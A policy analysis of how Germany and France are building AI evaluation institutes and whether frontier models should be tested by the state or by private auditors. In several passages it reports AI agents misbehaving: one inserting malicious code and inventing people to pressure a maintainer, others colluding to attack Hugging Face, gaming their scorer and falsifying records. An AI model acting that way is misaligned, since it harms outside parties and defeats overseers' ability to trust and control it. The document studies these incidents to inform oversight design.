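Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, sets out the wider remit that the DFKI researchers favour. It takes in ethical questions, data privacy and how far people stay in control of AI systems, and it extends to the AI that employers, hospitals, the police and other public authorities use. He describes two ideas of such an institute, as a laboratory for studying the dangers of frontier models and as a public institution that examines AI's effects across society.

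Three DFKI researchers, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, also have a different structure in mind. They developed a detailed concept with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Baum sits on the board of CERTAIN, a centre for trustworthy AI, which published *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* In it, he warns against building yet another centre and calls for "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, developers, industry, science and the authorities. The guiding principle is "not to slow down, but to enable". Such a structure partly answers the worry that a wide remit would overwhelm a small staff, because the institute could draw on other organisations for much of the work. But Japan's institute, which also brings together many ministries and research organisations, blames its layers of governance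 for making it slow.

Both camps have their own interests. Bitkom's more than 2,300 members include nearly all the big global technology companies, which have reason to prefer an institute with few subjects and no regulatory powers. OpenAI also supports an institute, according to its lobby register entry *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). The DFKI researchers could expect a networked institute with many subjects to involve centres like theirs. A third group, the TÜV-Verband, represents Germany's technical inspection companies. It wants test methods that work in practice and the existing testing organisations, which sell tests, to be closely involved.

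Bitkom has the stronger case on staffing. Specialists in cyberattack and biology are scarce, and an institute that also has to assess hiring software and hospital systems will have less time for them. Its case is weaker where it assumes that other authorities already handle the rest. A data protection authority may have the legal power to act against a discriminatory system but lack the engineers to find the fault. Some part of the German state needs that skill, but it need not be the institute that tests whether models can attack a power grid.

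The government has not clearly chosen either side. Pralle and colleagues read the June decision as mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has since announced that it will widen the range of subjects the institute covers and expand its capacity in a second phase. Pralle and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is harmful, because a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model wants to know whether the institute might later move towards regulation.

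They also ask which models the institute should watch. The AI Act singles out general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", but a specialised model can also be dangerous. Their example is a model trained on genomes that could help someone design a pathogen. The institute would need a definition that covers such models without including more than it could test.

### The proposal for a federally owned company

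The institute's permanent legal form is also undecided. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details. Bitkom wants a limited liability company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government, and Pralle and colleagues have worked out how it could operate. This would change only the institute's legal form, and testing would remain a task of the state.

Their model is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation. Despite its name, SPRIND is a company, owned entirely by the federal government, that funds risky inventions. A 2023 act gave it freedoms that ordinary federal agencies lack, two of which would matter for AISI Deutschland.

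The first concerns pay. Organisations that depend on federal money may not normally pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn, a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot*. This makes it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want. The 2023 act lets SPRIND decide on exceptions itself when it has compelling reasons, so it can make a candidate a binding offer without first asking a ministry. Bitkom wants a similar exemption for the new institute. Civil-service terms also make recruitment harder at Japan's institute.

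SPRIND's other freedom is to carry over 30% of its annual allocation and redeploy it within its approved purposes, whereas federal money normally lapses at the end of the year. If AISI Deutschland had the same right and the €75 million a year that Bitkom proposes, it could carry over up to €22.5 million. An institute might well need this freedom if it planned its computing needs in January and a developer released an unexpectedly capable model in October.

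The government would keep control as sole shareholder. It would appoint the managing director, have full rights to information and be able to give the company instructions. A separate company would also be easier to keep at a distance from the Federal Network Agency and the BSI.

However, a GmbH does not automatically have these freedoms. Pralle and colleagues stress that parliament would have to grant them by law, as it did for SPRIND, and they leave open whether a public authority could get similar ones. A company would also need a legal basis for handling classified information, which Bitkom expects to take longer than founding the company. The cabinet could therefore found the company quickly but still have to wait for the powers that justify creating it.

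### Money and the permanent seat

The launch announcement for AISI Deutschland gave neither a budget nor a number of posts, and the two ministries did not answer a question about them, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Most proposals for its budget range from €60 million to €75 million a year, about the level of the British institute. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that.

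More usefully, Bitkom would release the money in stages, and only as the institute hires people with the right reputation, starting with a technical director whom other researchers want to work for. This condition matters because funding can grow much faster than staff, as it has at Japan's institute. A large budget alone would not show that Germany could test a frontier model.

Politicians have disagreed most publicly about where the institute should be based. The government chose Berlin for the first phase but seems to have left the location for the second open. The Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, home to DFKI and CISPA, and its premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered to help with the costs and possibly to pay the rent for a while. Bavaria put forward Munich, and individual members of parliament argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. Germany has long spread federal institutions around the country,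 and the Saarland hopes the institute would help it become a technology centre. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because much of the work will be advising ministries at short notice, sometimes on classified matters. The federal intelligence service moved its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons.

### How France runs INESIA

INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, is led by two government offices. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is the part of the economy ministry responsible for industry. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) coordinates security policy for the prime minister. Germany similarly pairs a digital ministry with an interior ministry. In both countries, one partner mainly wants companies to use AI, while the other mainly wants to prevent attacks.

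INESIA represents France in international work on AI risks and gives scientific support to the authorities that apply AI rules, including the AI Act, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*, a trade-press report on its programme. The German ministries stress that their institute is not part of the regulatory system. The French ministries have made support for regulators the first area of INESIA's programme, though INESIA does not enforce the rules itself.

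Four members with different skills do the work. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into systems. Inria, the national research institute for computer science, contributes researchers. LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, has long experience of measuring whether products do what their makers claim. PEReN is a team of government data scientists who help French regulators examine digital platforms. Together they cover more of what an evaluator needs than Germany's two agencies do, particularly in research and measurement. None of them specialises in biological or chemical weapons.

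### INESIA's programme for 2026 and 2027

INESIA's members published their first common plan a year after the institute was created. It contains eleven projects in three areas and a cross-cutting strand.

Four of the projects support regulation. France has at least 16 authorities responsible for the AI Act, and INESIA will supply them with evaluation tools. The DGE will hold quarterly meetings to update the members on how the act is being applied. ANSSI and PEReN will test detectors of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with help from Viginum, the agency that tracks foreign manipulation of online debate. They plan an open library of reference material for this work.

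The fourth is SEPIA, which ANSSI has led since 2025. ANSSI, Inria and LNE are working with licensed security laboratories and the defence ministry's AI agency on ways to test the security of AI systems and of security products that use AI. They begin by cataloguing known attacks and defences, then develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. Outside auditors will carry out these tests, and LeMagIT expects ANSSI to certify the auditors. The French state would then write the method and check the auditors, and private firms would do the testing.

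The second area comes closest to the work of the British institute. It has three projects, on systemic risks, on AI agents and on France's place in the international network of institutes. LeMagIT presents the first as a counterweight to developers' own analyses, writing that outsiders generally have to take developers' word on offensive cyber capabilities and on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. This is too sweeping, since the British and American bodies test for some of these dangers, though they need not share their results with France. INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research, assess ways of reducing the risks and build sets of test data, then do the same for agents. This work is preparatory, and a report on a named frontier model would have to come later.

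The remaining four projects belong to the third area, on performance and reliability, and to the cross-cutting strand. In the third area, INESIA will organise competitions on particular evaluation tasks, open to French and foreign teams. The cross-cutting strand includes an annual scientific meeting and, more importantly, the software and hardware for running evaluations. The members intend to maintain datasets, test scripts and rankings of models and agents, using open-source components. They need these tools to repeat a test each time a developer releases a new model.

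The programme's one obvious weakness is that INESIA has set no public dates for its most important results, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the work is late.

In September 2026, Inria, a member of INESIA, launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The programme is part of France 2030, the government's investment plan, under which Inria manages national research programmes in digital technology. The €13.5 million is an endowment for the programme, not funding for INESIA as a whole, so it is not comparable with the annual budgets of other institutes.

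### The five questions for both institutes

An empty cell in the table again means that the answer is unknown.

| Question | Germany: AISI Deutschland | France: INESIA |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a standing body with money and staff? | In part: a virtual core of two agencies, with no published budget or number of posts | Yes, through four permanent members; Inria has €13.5 million for a related research programme |
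| Does its mandate cover testing frontier models? | Yes | In part: systemic risks and agents are one of three areas |
| Does it obtain models before release, and by what right? | | |
| Does it produce findings of its own? | | Test data, tools and rankings planned |
| Must anyone act on them? | No | INESIA has no enforcement role; it supplies tools to regulators that do |

The empty row on access matters most to Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse. In Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*, from autumn 2026, he says France needs its own test benches because they give developers a reason to talk to its researchers. Evaluation depends on what developers will share, such as a model's weights (its trained parameters). When a journalist asked which criteria a good evaluation should use, Sportisse referred to the international AI safety report led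 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This suggests the French tests are still at an early stage.

For Germany, Wählisch is more concerned with the last question. He asks which authority can demand a correction if the institute's researchers find a serious danger, and when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office should step in. The government has not answered these questions. He also wants the institute to have stable funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings, so that a new government could not easily redirect it as the Trump administration redirected the American one.

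Wählisch also warns about the tests themselves. In July 2026 an AI agent that the British institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented people to pressure one of the project's maintainers into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. If an experienced team can lose control of a test this way, a new team will need strict limits on outside access and constant monitoring in place before its first serious cyber evaluation.

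### Other European countries

Two recent lists of such institutes include no European countries other than Britain, Germany and France. Bitkom names nine countries that had built one by June 2026, of which only Britain and France are European. Wählisch also names the EU.

Other European governments also supervise AI. The AI Act requires every EU member state to appoint authorities that check AI products on its market. These authorities might one day need to understand frontier models, but their job is to enforce rules on the products that companies sell and use. The AI Office supervises the general-purpose models on which those products are built, so a smaller EU country can meet its obligations under the act without testing a frontier model.

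## The case that the market cannot be relied on to assess the most advanced capabilities

Developers test their own models, and private evaluators test many of them too, so a government needs a reason to spend public money on more testing. The best-known reason comes from Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the Bletchley summit. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that even they did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best models quickest. He concluded that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe.

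Of these claims, only those about national security and legitimacy support evaluation by the government in particular, since a private laboratory could check the companies' work as well as a ministry could.

People with different interests have since made similar arguments. *Radical Optionality*, a policy essay, argues that competition leads companies to invest too little in safety, and that markets are bad at handling risks to national security and democratic stability. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, holds that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules, and that this requires institutions able to evaluate frontier AI. Such an institution need not be part of the government, but Dean Ball, who is sceptical of heavy regulation, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the federal government itself should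 have a robust capacity to evaluate whether frontier systems could cause catastrophic harm in the hands of determined attackers.

### Paying for tests, requiring them and performing them

A government that expects the market to test too little can pay for more tests, require developers to arrange them, perform them with its own staff, or combine these approaches. German law requires cars to pass regular inspections, which private organisations such as the TÜV companies perform and car owners pay for. For the American crash-test ratings, the road safety agency chooses and buys the cars, pays independent laboratories to crash them and publishes the results. The British AI institute tests models with its own staff.

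The TÜV companies want the German arrangement extended to AI. Franziska Weindauer, head of the TÜV AI Lab, wants every new chatbot to pass a compulsory independent test before release, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). The companies would expect to gain from such a law, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

An argument for one of these policies may not support the other two. Most of the case against relying on the market supports public funding or a legal duty, and only a small part of it supports a public laboratory.

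### Developers judge products they profit from

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model may have to delay the release, add safeguards that annoy customers, or cancel the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline. It also describes how even honest colleagues who have worked closely together on a model can come to share the same assumptions and stop voicing doubts, so an outsider may find a fault that the whole team would miss.

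Some evidence suggests that outsiders find such faults. The British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025, according to an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. This is good evidence that a second set of testers is useful, but weaker evidence of a conflict of interest, because OpenAI voluntarily gave the institute access and acted on what it found.

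Developers also have reasons to test their models honestly. They would lose customers if someone used their model in a serious attack, and they know the model better than anyone else. They sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude Mythos. But outsiders can learn about models that a company withheld or repaired much more easily than about models it released after a test that was too easy.

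The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason for an outside check, though not necessarily by the state, as Britain's AI Security Institute has more or less conceded. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the benefits of independent tests by "governments or other third parties", including verifying companies' claims, improving safeguards, advancing the science of testing and keeping governments informed. The institute names only one additional benefit of tests by state bodies, their knowledge of national security.

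### Hired evaluators depend on developers

An evaluator hired by a developer has a reason to keep its client happy, because it wants the next contract and the developer can choose a more lenient competitor. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, but to counter this problem they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, developers to use standard contracts so that they cannot shop for a favourable verdict, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

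A separate problem is that evaluators, including those who charge nothing, depend on developers for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. An evaluator with a few days and only the public version might miss a dangerous capability because it could not test properly. If it complains in public, it may not get access to the next model.

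Better contracts could solve part of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators who work closely with a developer should, at a minimum, keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer and accept no payment that depends on the result. Rotating evaluators also makes them less likely to grow close to a developer, but each new team has to learn how that developer's systems work. Excluding everyone who has ever had ties to a frontier developer would be impractical, because many people with the right skills have worked for one.

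*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that when a developer withholds information, the evaluator should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that the developer cannot get a pass by withholding it.

However, a developer that dislikes these terms can hire an evaluator that does not insist on them. The same paper therefore recommends that legislators mandate evaluation and require companies to share the necessary information. This freedom to choose an evaluator is an argument for requiring tests, and perhaps for paying evaluators from a fund that developers do not control.

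Testing by the state would remove the fee, but the evaluator might still depend on developers for access, as the British and American bodies do. Bitkom believes that developers give the British institute access because they benefit from its expertise. If so, the institute also has to remain useful to the companies it tests. Only a legal right of access to the model would change that, and a legislature could give private evaluators the same right.

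### Most of the harm would fall on other people

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a "negative externality". If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the developer may lose some sales and a lawsuit, but the patients suffer most of the harm. A developer therefore has little reason to count such harm when deciding whether to pay for a test.

Suppose a test costs 2 and has a 1% chance of averting a harm of 10,000, of which the developer would bear 50. The test is worth 0.5 to the developer (1% of 50), so the developer would lose 1.5 by paying for it. It is worth 100 to society as a whole (1% of 10,000), which is fifty times its cost. The developer gains from testing only if it would bear more than 200, or 2% of the harm, because 1% of 200 is what the test costs.

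The developer can therefore have a reason to test even if it would bear less than half of the harm. Liability or fear for its reputation might be enough. The table gives some examples, again with invented numbers.

| Case | Harm the developer expects to bear | Value of the test to the developer | Gain or loss after paying 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A damaged reputation would cost another 200 in lost sales | 250 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
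| Courts would make the developer pay a tenth of the harm | 1,000 | 10 | +8 |
| The developer is liable for all the harm, but victims have a 1% chance of proving their case | 100 | 1 | −1 |
| The developer is liable for all the harm but has only 150 to pay with | 150 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Liability works well in the third row and fails in the last two. Victims of a cyberattack may not be able to prove which model the attackers used, or that the attack would have failed without it. The largest developers could pay for a great deal of ordinary damage, but none has enough assets to compensate the victims of a pandemic.

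Insurance might help, because an insurer that covers a developer's liability has its own reason to ask for tests. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm from AI, because the risks are new, hard to describe and potentially catastrophic. They hope audits will give insurers the data they need, but until then insurance cannot do much to create demand for them.

Reputation has a different weakness, because most customers cannot tell a careful developer's claims about its tests from similar claims that a careless one can make for less money. Brundage and colleagues warn that the careful developer may then lose business to its careless rival. A developer that tests mainly to reassure customers also profits from a pass, so it has a reason to choose an easy test.

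Developers do test their models, often at considerable expense, but the argument is that they will stop too early. The AI Security Institute distinguishes quick automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the report, from the most thorough ones, in which experts probe the model for several weeks. A developer might pay for the quick tests and skip the thorough ones. Delay makes the thorough ones even less attractive. If waiting for the result cost the developer another 20 in lost sales, the total cost would be 22, and testing would pay only if the developer bore more than 22% of the harm.

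The more serious objection to the 1% figure is that nobody knows how likely a given test is to avert a disaster. If the chance were one in 10,000, the test would be worth only 1 to society, half of what it costs, and the developer would be right to skip it. The chance also depends on what happens after the test, because a finding can avert a disaster only if someone acts on it. In 2023, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre made this criticism of Sunak's plan, saying that it would identify problems over time without any mechanism to limit the harm, and that Sunak seemed content to let companies go on marking their own homework.

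If the invented numbers were roughly right, the government could fix the shortfall without testing anything itself. In the starting case, a subsidy of 1.6 would leave the developer 0.1 better off testing than not testing. A legal duty would also work if the developer expected to lose more than 1.5 by ignoring it. The government could even pay a private laboratory the full 2, and the benefit to society would still far exceed the payment.

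Governments can make the same mistake as developers. A small country that expected to suffer 1% of the harm would value the test at only 1 and would leave it to someone else. The argument from externalities is therefore strongest for a group of countries that share the cost, or for a country large enough to suffer much of the harm itself.

### Some tests need secret knowledge

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs to know which steps amateurs usually fail at. A list of those steps would also help amateurs, so governments keep such knowledge secret. The AI Security Institute says that describing how an AI system could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular methods and the people who might use them. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI website from around mid-2024, concludes that only government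 bodies with the right authorisation may be able to run certain national security tests.

The private market in France seems to fit this description. LeMagIT reports that independent researchers and Giskard, a French company, examine risks such as the manipulation of information, but that outsiders mostly leave the most serious risks for the developers to assess. The reason may be secrecy, but it may also be that the tests are expensive and few customers want them.

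The strongest argument for testing by the state is that it requires knowledge that money alone cannot buy. A private evaluator can hire excellent biologists and still not know what an intelligence service knows about a particular terrorist group. For this reason, *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the American government should help prepare for AI risks to national security.

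But the argument does not apply to every test. Evaluators can learn much of what they want to know about cyberattacks from a mock company network, which requires skill but no secrets. Some people with access to secrets also do not work directly for the government, such as those at the United States' federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university organisations that work mainly for government agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists several, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that have experience of both AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings and technical staff.

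Technology may also let an evaluator test a model without revealing the questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the British institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They put the model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep its contents hidden even from the people running it, so the institute did not have to show Anthropic its questions and Anthropic did not have to hand over the model.

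The trial used GPT-2, a small public model, and a public set of questions, so no secrets were at risk. It showed that a government and a company can agree on such a procedure, but not yet that the procedure works for the largest models. Even if it does, someone with access to the secrets still has to write the questions and judge the answers. That person could work for a ministry or a cleared contractor, but the government has to decide whom to trust with the material.

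### Developers may keep the strongest models off the market

Customers also evaluate models. A bank that wants to use a model for its accounts can try it on old data first, and will not buy it if it performs badly. This protects the public only if the bank can get the model. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, or give them only to selected customers. Tests of public products would then reveal less and less about the most capable models.

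Keeping a model inside the company prevents some harm, since criminals cannot subscribe to it. But thieves might still steal the model, or it might do something its developer did not intend while running on the company's own computers.

When the selected customers are the most expert ones, a restricted release may bring better tests than a public one. This may be true of a security company that receives a model to find flaws in software. But such a customer looks for what it needs, and may not be free to publish what else it finds. If a developer shares a model with nobody, no customer can test it.

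The American framework has a similar gap. The 30 days of government access under the White House order depend on a planned release to trusted partners. If a developer plans no release, the timetable does not prompt it to bring the model to the government, although it may still ask officials to assess a model in development. The AI Security Institute has suggested linking tests to capability instead, for instance by testing a model during training once it exceeds the best existing one.

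Assessing withheld models would require evaluators to have a right of access before there is a product. A government could reserve this right for its own institute or give it to a licensed private evaluator. Withheld models are therefore a reason to require access, but little reason to prefer a state evaluator to a private one.

### Governments need findings that no customer would buy

A hospital may pay to find out whether a model reads scans correctly, but it is unlikely to pay to find out whether the same model would help a hostile state attack a thousand hospitals. The interior ministry would want to know this because it has to decide which systems to protect first.

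The June order in the United States contains several decisions of this kind. It directs agencies to speed up the defence of government networks and sets up a clearing house to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Officials are also supposed to help choose which partners get early access to the most capable models. They can make these decisions better if they know which kinds of attack a new model makes easier.

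In Germany, Bitkom complained in June 2026 that the federal government did not know in enough detail what frontier models could do. It wants the government to base decisions on reproducible test results, and it wants reports for the defence ministry and the National Security Council. The proposed institute would look for dangerous developments early and leave responding to attacks to others.

Foreign models make the need for such findings more urgent. Scale AI, a company with a commercial interest in evaluation, argues that the American government should be able to assess a new Chinese model within days, although Chinese developers will not voluntarily provide access. Many of these models have open weights, so the government could download them as soon as they are released. It would still need people and computers ready to test them, and a company that sells software to banks has no reason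 to keep such a team on standby.

The CEPA article observes that governments do not want to depend on developers' claims or on classified assessments by the United States. A minister in an allied country such as Germany who has to act on an American finding may not be allowed to see how the Americans reached it. Claudia Plattner, the president of the BSI, counted digital sovereignty among the German institute's aims when it opened, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*.

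Even so, a government could commission AI tests from private companies, just as it buys aircraft and satellite images from them. The case for testing in-house rests on speed, secrecy and the ability to recognise bad work. A ministry without technical staff cannot easily tell whether a contractor's reassuring report reflects a safe model or a weak test. The government therefore needs at least enough experts to set the questions, check the methods and repeat important tests, even if contractors run most of the tests.

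### How much the state has to do itself

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the state pay research and development centres to test models, while government agencies make the final decision. It objects that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency help set the standard for a covered model and then decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. The centres do not depend on money from developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Adding their assessment would take longer, but they already have government contracts and could start without building new facilities.

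This arrangement would meet most of the objections to the market. The testers would not profit from the model or need the developer's fees, and they could handle secrets. The government would still need access to the model, which it can get under the June order only if the developer agrees.

Political and ideological conflicts of interest are also a reason not to concentrate all testing in the state. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that these are harder to identify and contain than financial conflicts, which disclosure and recusal can control. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer can declare them and step aside, but an official who knows that the president wants a model released has nothing comparable to declare. The American government's decision to stop its own centre from publishing assessments shows how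 easily politics can affect a state evaluator's work, however good its tests are.

Requiring private tests avoids some of these problems, but only if enough qualified people can perform them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework for relying on certified assessors and evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The institute expects both to take several years to develop. It fears that Congress could cancel the states' AI laws before they are ready, leaving the country with a federal system that cannot yet work.

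The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. A law could reasonably require a developer to allow particular tests and disclose the results, but if it required a certificate of safety, neither a ministry nor a private laboratory could honestly provide one. As long as qualified private assessors remain scarce, a government that requires tests may have to train the testers, pay them or employ them itself.

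## The case for private evaluators under public rules

A government that wants independent tests can write the rules, decide who is qualified and leave the testing to companies and non-profits. Many countries check company accounts this way. The law requires an audit, and private accountants carry it out. France may do something similar for the security of AI systems, with its cybersecurity agency certifying the private firms that run the tests.

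Supporters of this arrangement accept that developers left to themselves would test too little. They argue that public rules can correct this, and that outside organisations would then do the testing better than a ministry. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because American states have gone furthest in writing such rules and American non-profits have the best-documented record of testing.

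### Reasons to keep the testing outside government

The first reason is pay. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and the companies they would test also want to hire them. Civil-service terms make hiring harder for public institutes, as in Japan, while a private laboratory can make a better offer. A country with few evaluators, like South Korea, could also pay such a laboratory for skills it cannot hire, though it would still need some experts to judge the work.

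Private organisations can also start sooner. Germany took more than two years just to decide on an institute, whereas an existing laboratory can start without a cabinet decision or a new budget line. The laboratory still needs the developer's consent, unless a law gives it access.

Competition between methods matters because nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. If a country has one official evaluator and its test misses a dangerous ability, everyone who relies on that evaluator will miss it too. Several evaluators using different methods are more likely to catch such a mistake, provided developers cannot pick the most lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants outside assessors to check the National Security Agency's judgements of models, cites as a precedent FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, outside assessors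 examine a service and government agencies decide whether to authorise it.

The last reason is that private evaluators are further removed from any one government's politics. A new administration can replace the head of a public institute and change the institute's purpose, but it cannot do that to a private non-profit.

### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. Its best-known published evaluation is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR gives models from different developers comparable tasks, so readers can follow progress across the industry without relying on each company's own tests.

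In the summer of 2026 METR also helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. In July many of them found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, four weeks after they agreed terms with OpenAI.

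The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of those active on the message board at the time joined anyway. At least 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained records that agents had falsified, though only in small experiments.

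Outsiders were able to publish these findings even though they embarrassed OpenAI, which is good evidence for private evaluation. But OpenAI had a large say in what they could investigate. It set the period under study, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out agents' use of similar message boards during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another one.

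According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had proposed that outsiders also examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

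Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, which is METR's standard policy, but they accepted free use of an OpenAI model to analyse the data. They valued this use, over six days and on one incident, at roughly $400,000, or 4% of the American centre's annual budget. An evaluator that refused such help would need a lot of money from another source.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by looking for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then took 100 messages at random, looked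 for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They had planned to stay two days, and they say the extra visits led them to revise the report significantly.

Even so, the three investigators could not read all of the transcripts, which numbered more than a thousand and in many cases ran to millions of words or word fragments. They left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. A state institute given the same six days would have faced the same problem.

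OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work in general and to state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where the text indicated otherwise, as in a passage on how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

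A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American plane crashes. The reader suggested that if companies would not grant this, the law should require it after sufficiently severe incidents. The criticism is fair, but the NTSB is a federal agency with legal powers, so the comparison supports compulsory access more than it supports private investigators.

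### Illinois orders audits and California registers auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither law kept the audit requirement advocates had wanted.

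The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor every year from 2028 if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which must not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the developer doesn't need the state's approval for its choice. The audit clause doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

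The auditor has a right to see all the material it reasonably needs, including full versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. This is an advantage over METR's position at OpenAI, because the developer must give some auditor access. The developer may still make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

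The audit covers compliance, not model capabilities. Each developer must write a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. A developer with lax thresholds could probably pass if it kept to them.

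A compliance audit can still reveal a lot, because the framework has to cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally, including models that get around the developer's oversight. After an incident like the one at OpenAI, an auditor could ask whether the company had followed its own rules for internal use. That subject is close to the questions about safeguards that METR had to leave out. But the auditor would not have to test a model, and might not have the staff to do so.

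California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. So a laboratory that only tests whether a model can help make a weapon would not have to register.

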